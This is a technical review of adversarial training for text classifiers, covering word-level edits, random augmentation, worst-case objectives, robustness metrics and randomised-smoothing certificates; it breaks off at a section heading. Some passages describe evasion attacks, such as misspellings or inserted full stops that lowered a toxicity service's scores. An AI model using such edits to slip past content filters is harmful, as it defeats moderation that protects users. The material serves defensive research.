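# Learned text-perturbation models for adversarial training of classifiers

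## Word-level edits, random corruption and adversarial training

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a restaurant review, or toxic or acceptable for an online comment. Neural classifiers learn from labelled examples and are often highly accurate on ordinary test text, but changing a few words or letters can make them much less accurate. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, misspelled the words that mattered most to each prediction, which lowered the accuracy of a word-level recurrent network by 68% on average. They kept the misspellings small so that a human reader would see much the same text.

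A common remedy is to train the classifier on both the original texts and damaged copies that keep the original labels. The developer can make the edits at random, which is easy, or train a second model to make them. This perturbation model, written q(x'|x), takes a text x and samples an edited version x'. The extra work is justified only if classifiers trained on learned edits withstand errors and attacks better than classifiers trained on random edits.

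Perturbation models fall into three types. An imitation model learns from recorded pairs of clean and erroneous text, such as a speaker's words and a speech recogniser's transcript of them. A reconstruction model masks or corrupts part of a text and then regenerates that part, usually with a different result. An adversarial generator receives a reward in training when its edits cause a classifier to make a mistake.

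### Counting edits

An edit here is the substitution, insertion or deletion of one word. Suppose a diner says "the food was not good at all" and a speech recogniser writes "uh the food was not could at". To count the errors, one lines the two sentences up:

| Spoken | – | the | food | was | not | good | at | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed | uh | the | food | was | not | could | at | – |
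| Edit | insertion | | | | | substitution | | deletion |

Word error rate is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of words in the reference, which here is the spoken sentence. That gives (1 + 1 + 1) / 7, or 43%. The edits are counted using the alignment that requires the fewest, and that smallest number is the edit distance between the two texts. Both sentences have seven words, but comparing them position by position would find all seven wrong, because the stray "uh" pushes everything along by one. The rate can exceed 100%, since a transcript may contain any number of inserted words.

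The same count works on characters. Gao and colleagues turn "Team" into "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam", and propose edit distance as a workable measure of how much an attacker has changed a text. Image researchers usually measure the size of the difference between two arrays of pixel values, but this doesn't work for words, which are symbols and can't be subtracted from one another.

### Label preservation

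A small edit distance does not guarantee that the label still fits. Deleting "not" from the diner's sentence leaves "The food was good at all", which is clumsy English, but a reader would probably call the review favourable. That deletion is one edit in seven words, or 14%. The recogniser's transcript is three times as far from the original but keeps the "not", so a reader might well guess that the diner was unhappy.

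Label preservation means that a human reader would still give an edited text its original label. Every method of training on edited text relies on this, because the edited copy inherits the label automatically. If an edit deletes "not" from "the food was not good at all" and both versions enter the training data marked negative, the classifier gets evidence that "not" makes no difference.

Some classifiers already fail to change their answer when an edit changes the correct label. Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues, in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, tested two neural networks on "the movie was bad" and "the movie was not bad". One network averaged word vectors without regard to order, and the other built up the sentence along its grammatical tree. Both labelled both sentences negative. On 92 film-review sentences, each with a negation and a contrasting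 conjunction such as "but", both networks predicted negative about 70% of the time. On the 48 sentences that were actually positive, their accuracy was 37.5% and 41.7%. These models are old and weak by present standards. Robustness research usually focuses on the opposite error, in which a classifier changes its answer when it should not. Training on edits that break the label reduces that error but makes classifiers more likely to keep their answer when it should change.

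### Random corruption

Ordinary dropout, the oldest of the random methods discussed here, acts on the network rather than the text. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) switch off randomly chosen units during training so that units cannot depend on particular other units. They aimed to stop large networks from overfitting to quirks of the training set.

Word dropout applies the same idea to the input. *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification* (2018) describes the usual form, which randomly keeps each word or replaces it with the vector for an unknown word, independently of the other words. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) has a variant that drops every occurrence of a word in the sentence at once, and interprets the effect as encouraging the model not to depend on single words. That is desirable for "food"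 but less clearly so for "not". Random masking differs from word dropout only in using a special mask symbol as the placeholder, which matters when the classifier's earlier training included that symbol.

Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, short for Easy Data Augmentation, put together four operations that need nothing more than a synonym dictionary. For each new copy of a sentence, the program picks one of them at random:

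- synonym replacement, which swaps n randomly chosen content words for synonyms;
- random insertion, which puts a synonym of some content word at a random position, n times;
- random swap, which exchanges the positions of two words, n times;
- random deletion, which removes each word with probability p.

For a sentence of l words, n = αl and p = α. The table shows the result of applying each method to the diner's sentence, with the random choices made by hand.

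| Method | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | the food was not good at all (some hidden units are off) |
| Word dropout | the (unknown word) was not good at all |
| Random masking | the food was not (mask) at all |
| EDA, synonym replacement | the nutrient was not good at all |
| EDA, random insertion | the food was not nutrient good at all |
| EDA, random swap | the good was not food at all |
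| EDA, random deletion | the food was good at all |

If the four operations are equally likely and α is 0.1, each copy has a 2.5% chance of losing its "not" to random deletion, as in the last row. Wei and Zou recommend four copies per sentence at that setting, so about one in ten sentences whose label depends on "not" would get at least one copy with a wrong label. For training sets of 500 examples, they recommend α = 0.05 and sixteen copies, which raises the figure to about 18%. Most sentences' labels do not depend on a single word, so the overall rate of wrong labels must be lower.

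EDA helped the models of its day. Across five classification tasks, with convolutional and recurrent networks, Wei and Zou report an average gain of 3.0 percentage points with 500 training examples and 0.8 points with the full training sets. Deletion gave its largest gains at low α and severely hurt performance at high α. To test whether the edits preserved the labels, they fed edited sentences to a trained network and plotted its internal representations. The edited sentences landed close to their originals, so Wei and Zou infer that the labels were mostly preserved. This is weak evidence that a reader would give both sentences the same label, because a network that is insensitive to "not" will also place "good" and "not good" close together.

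Wei and Zou expected little benefit for models with large-scale pretraining, and cite a study that found a negligible gain for one such model. Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *AEDA*, argue that the deletion step loses information and misleads the network. They instead insert only random punctuation marks, which keeps every word in its original order, and report higher accuracy than EDA on all five datasets they tried.

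### Masked language models

Random methods choose words without regard to the sentence, whereas a masked language model supplies words that fit it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to fill in gaps in a large body of unlabelled text. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, then replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The network predicts the original token at each chosen position from the context on both sides, giving a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some of the chosen tokens are left unmasked because the mask symbol never appears when the network later learns an ordinary task, and a network that had only made predictions at mask symbols would be poorly prepared for that.

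The pretrained network can be trained further on labelled examples to serve as a classifier, and it can also produce edits. *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation* (2018) explains how to do this by masking a word and replacing it with one the model predicts for that position. In "the food was not (mask) at all", "cheap" and "bad" would both fit. If the masked word was "good", replacing it with "bad" gives a fluent sentence with the opposite label. A model trained only to fill gaps has learned to produce fluent text, but not to preserve the label.

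Masked models remain in use for classification. *NeoMME* (2026) cites a comparison of models with matched shapes and training data, in which masked encoders did better at classification and retrieval and left-to-right models did better at generating text. However, *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that left-to-right training followed by masked training beats masked training alone. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) applies a similar sequence to ModernBERT, a more recent masked encoder.

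### Three training objectives

Training a classifier means choosing its parameters θ to make a loss L(θ, x, y) small on average over labelled texts (x, y). The loss is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. There are three main ways to bring edits into this, and in each of them the edited text x' keeps the label y:

```
Average loss:     min_θ  E_(x,y)  E_{x' ~ q(x'|x)} [ L(θ, x', y) ]

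Worst-case loss:  min_θ  E_(x,y)  max_{x' in S(x)} [ L(θ, x', y) ]

Generator game:   min_θ  max_φ  E_(x,y)  E_{x' ~ q_φ(x'|x)} [ L(θ, x', y) − λ d(x, x') ]
```

E stands for an average. In the average-loss objective, edits come from a fixed distribution q, so a rare edit contributes little even if it greatly increases the classifier's loss. Training on this objective is data augmentation. The distribution q can come from EDA or from an imitation or reconstruction model that has already been trained, so an edit can be learned without being adversarial.

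The worst-case objective considers a set S(x) of allowed edited versions of x, say all texts within two substitutions, and counts only the loss on the most damaging one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave this objective its standard form for images. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the most damaging change, and the developer solves the outer minimisation by training the model to reduce the resulting loss. If the worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no allowed change can cause an error there. A small average loss doesn't guarantee this.

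In the generator game, a perturbation model with its own parameters φ takes over the search. It trains to maximise the classifier's loss minus λ times the distance d between the edited text and the original, while the classifier trains to minimise the loss. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni et al., 2022) groups this with defences based on generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of networks trained against each other. The term "adversarial training" covers both the worst-case objective and the generator game.

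In a made-up example, a text has ten allowed edits. Nine give a loss of 0.1, one gives 3.0, and the unedited text also has a loss of 0.1. If q picks evenly among the ten edits, the average loss is 0.39, while the worst-case loss is 3.0. If each edit has distance 1 and λ is 1, the damaging edit scores 3.0 − 1 = 2.0 for the generator and leaving the text unchanged scores 0.1, so the generator's training shifts probability towards the damaging edit until the classifier has learned to handle it. If λ is 4, the damaging edit scores 3.0 − 4 = −1.0, and the generator does best by leaving the text unchanged.

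The inner maximisation is difficult for text. For images, Mądry and colleagues increase the loss by following its gradient in small steps, but there is no small step from one word to the next. Checking every candidate also soon becomes impractical. With 50 possible replacements for each of the diner's seven words, there are 52,851 texts within two substitutions, counting the original, and allowing a third substitution adds over four million. Attack programs therefore search only part of S(x), so the loss they find is a lower bound on the true maximum and the guarantee no longer holds.

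Adversarial edits can be simple. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that rank search results or grade chatbot answers. One of their attacks uses only character insertions, deletions and swaps, together with word duplications, deletions and swaps. These edits closely resemble the EDA operations, but they are adversarial because the program tries many and keeps the ones that raise the model's score for a bad text.

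Selecting for high loss also makes labels harder to preserve. Suppose S(x) contains "the food was good at all", produced by deleting "not" from a negative review and still labelled negative. A classifier that has learned English properly will label it positive and incur a very high loss, so the maximisation will tend to pick this text, which random deletion would produce only occasionally. The better the classifier, the more the search favours edits that have changed the correct label. The distance penalty in the generator game doesn't prevent this, because deleting "not" counts as one edit, like deleting any other word.

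### Accidents and evasion

Natural noise consists of human or machine errors not meant to deceive, such as typos and misheard words. Goyal and colleagues define an attack as a deliberate attempt to make a network fail by distorting its input. They mention experiments in which extra full stops and spaces inside comments lowered the toxicity scores from Perspective, Google's comment-rating service. A misspelling can be either noise or an attack, but a typist's slips do not depend on the classifier, whereas an attacker tries edits until one works.

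Natural noise and deliberate evasion call for different objectives, at least in principle. The average loss is the right target for natural noise if q resembles the noise's distribution, but an evader aims for the worst case. A method may do well on one problem and poorly on the other, so a result on typing errors is only indirect evidence about attacks.

### Measures of robustness

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test texts right, an attack program then tries to edit each of those 900, and it succeeds on 450. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, reports five quantities that would come out as follows:

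| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | accuracy on unedited text | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack | accuracy once the attack has done its work | 45% |
| Attack success rate | successful attacks as a share of attempts | 50% |
| Performance drop rate | fall in accuracy relative to clean accuracy | 50% |
| Number of queries | average calls to the classifier per successful attack | depends on the attack |

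Names and denominators vary between papers. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) also divides successes by the texts attempted, but *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports an "adversarial accuracy" equal to 100% minus the success rate. In the example that would be 50%, five points above the accuracy under attack, because it excludes the 100 texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Papers have to report clean accuracy alongside any of these figures, because a classifier that answers "positive" to everything has an attack success rate of zero.

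It also matters which model the attack was for. A fresh attack searches for edits against the hardened classifier itself. A transferred attack reuses texts made for another model, and Gao and colleagues found that such texts can also mislead similar models. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) draws the same line under the names "targeted" and "static". (Other authors use "targeted" for attacks that aim at a particular wrong label.)

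Transferred attacks are usually weaker, sometimes much weaker. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) tested transfer with Amazon reviews edited by TextFooler, a synonym-substitution attack. All of the edited reviews misled the original model, but only 46.56% misled a version with dropout. Because the edits were tuned to the original model's weak points, the experiment doesn't show how many errors a new search against the dropout version would find, or how much dropout reduced the model's vulnerability.

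A fresh attack can also understate how vulnerable a classifier is if it stops early. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* notes that accuracy under attack is higher when the attack is allowed fewer queries. Because the field has no agreed query limit, the paper sets none in its own tests. Tamber and colleagues let their search score 256 candidate texts per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 candidates for a single text, and warn that weaker budgets can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

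## What theory says about random, learned and worst-case edits

An attack program can score over a hundred thousand edited versions of a single text, but a classifier usually trains on only a handful. When harmful edits are rare, whether that handful includes any depends heavily on the distribution they are drawn from.

### The odds of meeting a harmful edit

With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are 10 × 30,000 = 300,000 ways to pick a position and a word for a substitution in a ten-word text, counting the picks that leave the text unchanged. If exactly one single-word substitution makes the classifier err, uniform random substitution picks it once in 300,000 draws on average. A perturbation model that gives this substitution a probability of 0.02 picks it once in 50 draws on average.

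If training uses one edited copy of the text in each of ten passes through the data, the chance that it includes the harmful edit is 18% with the perturbation model and 0.003% with uniform substitution. Reaching a 95% chance takes 149 draws with the perturbation model and about 900,000 with uniform substitution.

These figures measure how often the classifier sees harmful edits during training, and the gain in robustness may be much smaller. If 6,000 of the 300,000 substitutions were harmful, uniform sampling would also hit one every 50 draws on average. Edits are also related, so a classifier that has learned to handle "tasty" in place of "good" may handle "delicious" without having seen that substitution.

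An edit to which the perturbation model assigns zero probability never appears in training. A model fitted to keyboard slips may assign almost no probability to synonyms, whereas uniform sampling can produce every possible substitution. A developer could draw half the edits from each. The harmful edit would then appear about once in 100 draws, and every other substitution at least once in 600,000, but that minimum rate is too low to teach the classifier much about any particular edit.

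### Learned perturbation sets

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, worked out what a learned model has to cover. Their data are pairs, each with an original x and a changed version x̃, such as a photograph and the same photograph in fog. A generator g takes x and a vector z of latent numbers, which stand for the unrecorded details of the change, and outputs a changed version of x. The learned perturbation set is everything the generator can produce while z stays inside a ball of radius ε:

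```
S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }
```

To fit g, they use a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks. The encoder receives both x and x̃ and outputs a normal distribution over the values of z that could account for the change. The prior network outputs such a distribution from x alone. The decoder is g itself, and rebuilds x̃ from x and z. Training maximises

```
E[ log p(x̃ | z, x) ]  −  KL( encoder's distribution ‖ prior's distribution )
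```

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. The expectation rewards accurate rebuilding, and the KL term keeps the encoder close to values of z that the prior makes likely. After training, the developer discards the encoder and takes z from a ball that the prior network centres and scales for each x.

Wong and Kolter ask for two properties:

- *Necessary subset*: the set contains something within a small distance δ of the real changed version x̃.
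- *Sufficient likelihood*: the model gives x̃ at least a stated probability (strictly, a probability density), averaged over z.

Worst-case training needs the necessary subset property because it can only find edits that are in the set it searches. Augmentation samples edits instead, so it needs sufficient likelihood for harmful edits to appear often enough to affect training. In the ten-word example, uniform substitution has the necessary subset property with zero error, but it gives the harmful edit a likelihood of only 1/300,000.

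They prove that a well-trained autoencoder has both properties. The decoder's distribution is normal with unit variance, so its log-likelihood is a constant minus half the squared error between the rebuilt image and the real one. A good training score therefore means a small average error D when z comes from the encoder. Any region that holds a share 1 − α of the encoder's probability must contain a point with an error of at most D/(1 − α), since otherwise the region alone would push the average above D. With D = 0.010 and α = 0.05, some z in the region has an error of at most about 0.0105. A small KL term then ensures that a ball around the prior's centre contains this z.

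For sufficient likelihood, the bound applies to the average error over the whole ball and includes a factor that grows exponentially with the KL terms. The bounds become tight when the KL terms are zero, but in the experiment on corrupted photographs the KL term was 69.3. The measured errors are more informative. They averaged 0.005 for the closest point in the set and 0.029 for a random sample.

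Neither property keeps out changes that alter the correct label. A set that contained every possible image would have the necessary subset property too.

Wong and Kolter tested the learned sets on small photographs with twelve kinds of corruption and on the task of labeling materials in a scene under varied lighting. The worst-case columns give accuracy after a search of the learned set at the largest radius tested.

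| Training data | Corruption, ordinary | Corruption, worst case | Lighting, ordinary | Lighting, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real changed images | 87.7% | 17.8% | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 90.5% | 43.4% | 41.5% | 24.7% |
| Worst-case search of the learned set | 90.3% | 55.6% | 41.7% | 35.4% |

Training on random samples from the learned set worked better than training on the real corruptions but worse than training on the real lighting changes, so a generator does not reliably improve on the data it learned from. Training with worst-case search gave the best worst-case accuracy on both tasks. However, the test drew its worst cases from the same learned set as the training examples, which favours models trained on that set.

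These experiments all use images, and several steps fail for text because it is discrete. A text decoder has to output probabilities over words, so the proof, which relies on squared error, does not directly apply. A small approximation error is also more dangerous in text. A photograph with an error of 0.005 looks much like its target, but the nearest available text may be missing a "not", which reverses the meaning. And as z changes, the output text stays the same and then changes abruptly, so a search over z has no gradient to follow.

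Text has the advantage that a model that writes word by word gives an exact probability for any edited text (for a given z, if it uses one), so a developer can check sufficient likelihood on recorded errors kept out of training. A developer could also define the learned set as all texts x' with q(x'|x) ≥ τ. Because probabilities sum to one, this set has at most 1/τ members, or 1,000 if τ = 0.001. A program could find the true worst case by running the classifier on every member, which is impractical for the set of all texts within a few substitutions. However, an attacker has no reason to use only texts in the learned set.

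### Random and worst-case deletion in linear classifiers

The effect of random deletion on a linear classifier's weights can be calculated. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) studies models such as logistic regression, where each word j in a text adds its weight β_j to a score. Training applies word dropout, deleting each word with probability δ, and multiplies the remaining words' contributions by 1/(1 − δ) so that the average score doesn't change.

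The logistic loss is a convex function of the score, so random variation in the score raises the average loss even though the average score stays put. To a second-order approximation, the total rise over the training texts is

```
½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σ_j β_j² · Σ_i π_i (1 − π_i) x_ij²
```

Here x_ij is 1 if text i contains word j and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the classifier's predicted probability that text i is positive. An ordinary weight penalty applies the same multiplier to every β_j², whereas the dropout penalty's multiplier is larger if word j is common, and larger still if the word occurs in texts on which the classifier is unsure. The formula does not use the labels, so unlabelled text can also help to estimate the penalty.

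Suppose that δ is 0.5 and that "food" occurs in 3,000 reviews, where π(1 − π) averages 0.21. The penalty on its weight is then 315 β². If "inedible" occurs in ten reviews and the classifier is 98% sure of each, the penalty is only 0.098 β². The classifier can therefore give "inedible" a large weight with almost no penalty. Wager and colleagues present this as a strength of dropout, and it is sensible for ordinary text, where a rare word may be excellent evidence. It is less desirable when an attacker can remove that evidence by misspelling one word.

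Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, train a linear classifier for that situation. For each training text, an imagined adversary deletes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer, and the classifier has to do well on what remains. The worst deletion is easy to find for a linear classifier, because each feature's contribution is its weight times its value. They show that choosing the best weights against such deletions is a quadratic programme, a standard type of problem that software can solve exactly. They apply the method to spam filtering and handwritten digits.

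The two kinds of training differ in how strongly they discourage a classifier from relying on a single word. For example, two classifiers might both give a negative review a score of 3.0 in favour of the correct label, but one gets the whole score from one word and the other gets 0.5 from each of six words.

| Logistic loss | One word worth 3.0 | Six words worth 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.049 | 0.049 |
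| Average under dropout, δ = 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.053 |
| Worst deletion of one word | 0.693 | 0.079 |

Spreading the weight lowers the loss by 0.048 under dropout and by 0.614 under worst-case deletion, about thirteen times as much. (Globerson and Roweis use the hinge loss instead, which also favours the six-word classifier.) The quadratic formula is also least accurate for the one-word classifier, where attacks matter most. It predicts that dropout will raise that classifier's loss by 0.023, but the actual rise is 0.052.

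In a deep classifier, a word's contribution depends on the words around it, so neither calculation applies exactly. They still give reason to expect random deletion to help more against typical word loss than against an attacker who chooses which word to remove.

### A certificate from random deletion

Random deletion can also support a proof of robustness if the developer uses it when the classifier is running as well as in training. In this technique, called randomised smoothing, a base classifier labels many randomly damaged copies of the input, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) damages the copies by random deletion.

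Each copy of a text loses each word independently with probability p, and m is the share of copies of the original text that receive the winning label. An attacker substitutes r words. We then compare the original and edited texts when the same randomly chosen positions are deleted from both.

1. With probability p^r, all r altered positions vanish. The two copies are then identical, so the base classifier gives them the same label.
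2. In the other copies, a share 1 − p^r, anything may happen. At worst the original received the winning label in all of them, and the edited text receives it in none.
3. The winning label's score therefore falls by at most 1 − p^r, from m to m − 1 + p^r.

With two possible labels, the decision cannot change while this bound stays above one half. If p = 0.9 and m = 0.99, the score is at least 0.99 − 1 + 0.531 = 0.521 after six substitutions, and the bound drops to 0.468 after seven, so the certificate covers six. The theorem in RS-Del also gives six, since its certified radius is log(1 + ½ − m) / log p, rounded down, and log 0.51 / log 0.9 is 6.39.

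The argument extends to insertions and deletions. If the attacker inserts r words, the noise deletes all of them with probability p^r and leaves an ordinary copy of the original, so the score is at least p^r × m, or 0.526 for six insertions. If the attacker only deletes words, the share of copies with the wrong label is at most (1 − m)/p^r, which stays below one half for up to 37 deletions. Substitutions are therefore the most damaging, and the certificate covers any mixture of six edits, even though the noise contains only deletions.

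The proof holds for any base classifier, but in practice the classifier has to label texts with 90% of their words missing, and a conventionally trained one generally does this badly. Huang and colleagues therefore train theirs on copies of texts with words randomly deleted. The certificate applies only to the vote across such copies, not to a classifier that had the same training but reads each text once with no words deleted.

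Because m cannot exceed 1, the deletion rate p limits the radius to 6 edits at p = 0.9, 13 at 0.95 and 68 at 0.99. In the RS-Del experiments on malware detection, where the "words" are the bytes of a program file, the median certified radius equaled this limit at all three rates. At p = 0.995, the median was 137 bytes, typically about 0.06% of the file, and accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for an unsmoothed detector.

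Short texts are harder to certify. At p = 0.9, 48% of the copies of "the food was not good at all" lose all seven words, and the base classifier has to give every empty copy the same label. If that label is "positive", the sentence can score at most 0.522 for "negative". The bound for a single substitution is then at most 0.422, which is below 0.5, so even one edit can't be certified.

Deleting "not" from this sentence should change the answer, so a certificate for one deletion would guarantee a mistake on either the original or the edited sentence. Huang and colleagues raise the same objection to certificates that allow arbitrary word substitutions, and note that other researchers have restricted the attacker to synonyms for this reason.

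### Certified results on text

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) extend the deletion certificate to more than two labels and test it on five text datasets. Their base classifier is RoBERTa, a masked language model like BERT. They estimate the certified radius from 4,000 random copies of each text, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Average words | Unsmoothed accuracy | Accuracy and median radius, p = 0.9 | Accuracy and median radius, p = 0.95 |
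|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7%, 3 edits | 87.8%, 3 edits |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2 edits | 85.6%, 3 edits |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 6 edits | 97.8%, 10 edits |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3%, 6 edits | 96.1%, 10 edits |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2%, 5 edits | 92.1%, 8 edits |

Length is only part of the explanation. The film reviews are as long as the emails in the spam dataset, but their median radius at p = 0.9 is two edits, compared with six for the emails. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment often depends on a few words, while signs of fake news appear throughout an article. Raising p to 0.99 increases the median radius for spam to 25 edits, at 84.2% accuracy, but accuracy on AG-News falls to 25.1%, about the same as guessing among its four topics.

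A certificate gives only a lower bound on robustness, so a smoothed classifier may withstand many attacks beyond its certified radius. On film reviews, fresh attacks with TextFooler left the unsmoothed classifier with 8.0% accuracy and CERT-ED with 54.0%. Some of these figures are probably too high, because Huang and colleagues stop any attack that reaches ten minutes and count it as failed. Another attack, Clare, uses a masked language model to replace, insert and merge words. On the satirical news, every Clare run against CERT-ED timed out, so CERT-ED's measured accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy of 93.2%.

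The paper also tests RanMASK, an earlier method that votes over randomly masked copies and certifies robustness only to substitutions. CERT-ED did better against every substitution and character attack. But on film reviews, RanMASK kept 81.9% accuracy against an attack that inserts words, compared with 71.1% for CERT-ED. The comparison may overstate RanMASK's robustness, because it is about three times slower and so leaves an attacker fewer attempts within the ten-minute limit.

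Other certificates cover only synonyms. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) computes one without random noise. The method encloses the vectors of a word and its permitted synonyms in a box, then calculates upper and lower limits for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the lowest score for the correct label is above the highest score for any other, no combination of synonyms can change the decision. Training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas an attack can provide only a lower bound. The limits tend to widen at each layer, which makes the method hard to use on large networks.

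*SAFER*, by Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), also uses voting, replacing each word with a random draw from a list of its synonyms. The proof resembles the one for deletion. If the lists for a word and its substitute are equally long and share 80% of their entries, three substitutions shift the score by at most 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, match the noise to the kind of edit. For synonym substitution, they make closer synonyms more likely than distant ones. They shuffle words at random for reordering, add Gaussian noise to the word vectors for insertions, and blank out words at random for deletions. For insertions and deletions, they also shuffle the whole text. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of texts whose label is both correct and certified, for BERT at the lowest noise level. The SAFER figures come from Zhang, Hong and colleagues' own runs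 of SAFER.

| Dataset | SAFER, synonyms | Text-CRS, synonyms | Text-CRS, reordering | Text-CRS, insertion | Text-CRS, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 90.2% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| IMDB | 86.4% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

Text-CRS beat SAFER in 17 of 18 combinations of dataset, network and noise level. But the percentages come without a radius, so they do not show how many edits a text can withstand.

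Huang and colleagues argue in the CERT-ED paper that the Text-CRS certificates for insertion and deletion cover very little, and simple arithmetic supports this for deletion. Text-CRS measures a shuffle by adding up how far each word moves. Deleting the first of n words moves the other n − 1 words by one place each and moves the blank left behind n − 1 places to the end, for a total of 2(n − 1). The certified total cannot exceed n, so in any text of more than two words, deleting the first word falls outside the certificate, although a deletion near the end may fall inside it. The 91.4% for film reviews is therefore not the share of reviews that are safe from any one deletion.

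### What a learned generator would need

The voting proofs depend on how much the distribution of damaged copies of the original text overlaps with that of the edited text. If the two distributions share at least a fraction s of their probability, no classifier's score can differ between them by more than 1 − s. For random deletion, s is at least p^r, which follows directly from odds the developer fixed in advance. Huang and colleagues point out in RS-Del that the noise only has to give similar distributions for similar inputs and does not have to resemble the attack.

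This requirement conflicts with the one in the sampling example. Good training edits concentrate on the changes that harm the classifier on a particular text, whereas noise is suitable for a proof if it hardly depends on the text.

A learned generator computes its probabilities from the whole text, so changing one word can change them everywhere. Suppose a network normally sets the deletion rate for each word of a ten-word text at 0.9, but when an attacker substitutes one word, the rates for the other nine fall to 0.8. For each of those nine words, the old and new distributions overlap by 90%, so the guaranteed overlap for the whole text is 0.9 × 0.9⁹ = 0.35. That is too little to certify even one edit, because a perfect score of 1 could fall to 0.35. A proof would need a limit on how far the generator's output can shift for every text and permitted edit, which is a robustness certificate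 for the generator and may be as hard to obtain as one for the classifier.

One way around this is to add the known noise to the generator's latent vector z, as Wong and Kolter do with Gaussian noise to certify image models. The guarantee then covers only changes that the generator can produce, up to a given distance in latent space instead of a given number of edits.

Another option is to delete words at random and then have a learned model fill in the text from the words that remain. The RS-Del proof allows any base classifier, so the filling model can count as part of the classifier, and the certificate still holds as long as that model never receives the deleted words. A good filling model might raise m by giving the classifier more readable text, but it could not raise the limit set by p, which is still six edits at p = 0.9.

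## Experiments with models trained on recorded errors

Edits used to train a classifier for natural noise should resemble the errors that will appear in its input, whereas deletion noise can support a proof without resembling any real error. Imitation models learn to produce realistic edits from recorded pairs of clean and erroneous text. Most experiments on these models date from 2019 to 2021, and some of the classifiers were small even for that time. The tests involve misheard, misread and misspelled words, not deliberate attacks.

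### Confusion tables

The simplest imitation model is a table of counts, called a confusion matrix. A program aligns each erroneous text with its clean version and counts how often each word was kept, replaced or deleted. If a speech recogniser processes "good" 200 times and transcribes it correctly 180 times, as "could" 12 times and as "would" 6 times, and omits it twice, the model replaces "good" with "could" with probability 0.06 and deletes it with probability 0.01.

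Entries can also be phrases. *An Approach to Improve Robustness of NLP Systems against ASR Errors* (Cui, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a recogniser transcribed "what is" as "what's" 15 times, "and" four times, "with" twice and "uh what's" once, and left the phrase out 11 times. A program that samples in proportion to these counts deletes the phrase a third of the time.

A developer without recorded pairs can use a pronouncing dictionary to swap words for others that sound similar. Cui and colleagues test a rule-based method of this kind for comparison, which favours replacements that are common in ordinary text. Its candidates for "good" are "would", "should", "could", "wood", "hood" and "goode". It picks "would" 39% of the time because the word is common, regardless of whether any recogniser mistakes "good" for "would".

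A realistic model also has to get the error rate of each word right. Wang, Fazel-zarandi and colleagues (2020), in *Data Augmentation for Training Dialog Models Robust to Speech Recognition Errors*, keep correct recognitions in the table, so the sampled "replacement" is often the original word, and easily misheard words go wrong more often than others. To simulate a recogniser with a different overall error rate, they multiply every word's chance of coming through correctly by the same factor:

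```
1 − new rate for the word       1 − new overall rate
─────────────────────────   =   ────────────────────
1 − old rate for the word       1 − old overall rate
```

Lowering the overall error rate from 30% to 20% multiplies each word's accuracy by 0.8/0.7, or 1.14. A word that the recogniser gets right 50% of the time is then right 57% of the time, but an accuracy of 90% would become 103% and has to be capped, so the simulated error rate only approximates the target.

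*NAT* (Noise-Aware Training; Namysl, Behnke and Köhler, 2020) applies the same approach to characters. It adds an empty slot before, between and after the letters of each word, so that "good" becomes four letters and five slots. The program then randomly keeps, replaces or deletes each letter, and leaves each slot empty or fills it with a letter. The probabilities can come from a table of recorded errors, such as those of optical character recognition (OCR) software, which converts images of pages into text and may read "is" as "1s" or "nice" as "mice". Another version learns nothing from data, and instead makes insertion, deletion and substitution equally likely and chooses new letters uniformly at random.

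### From counts to a sequence model

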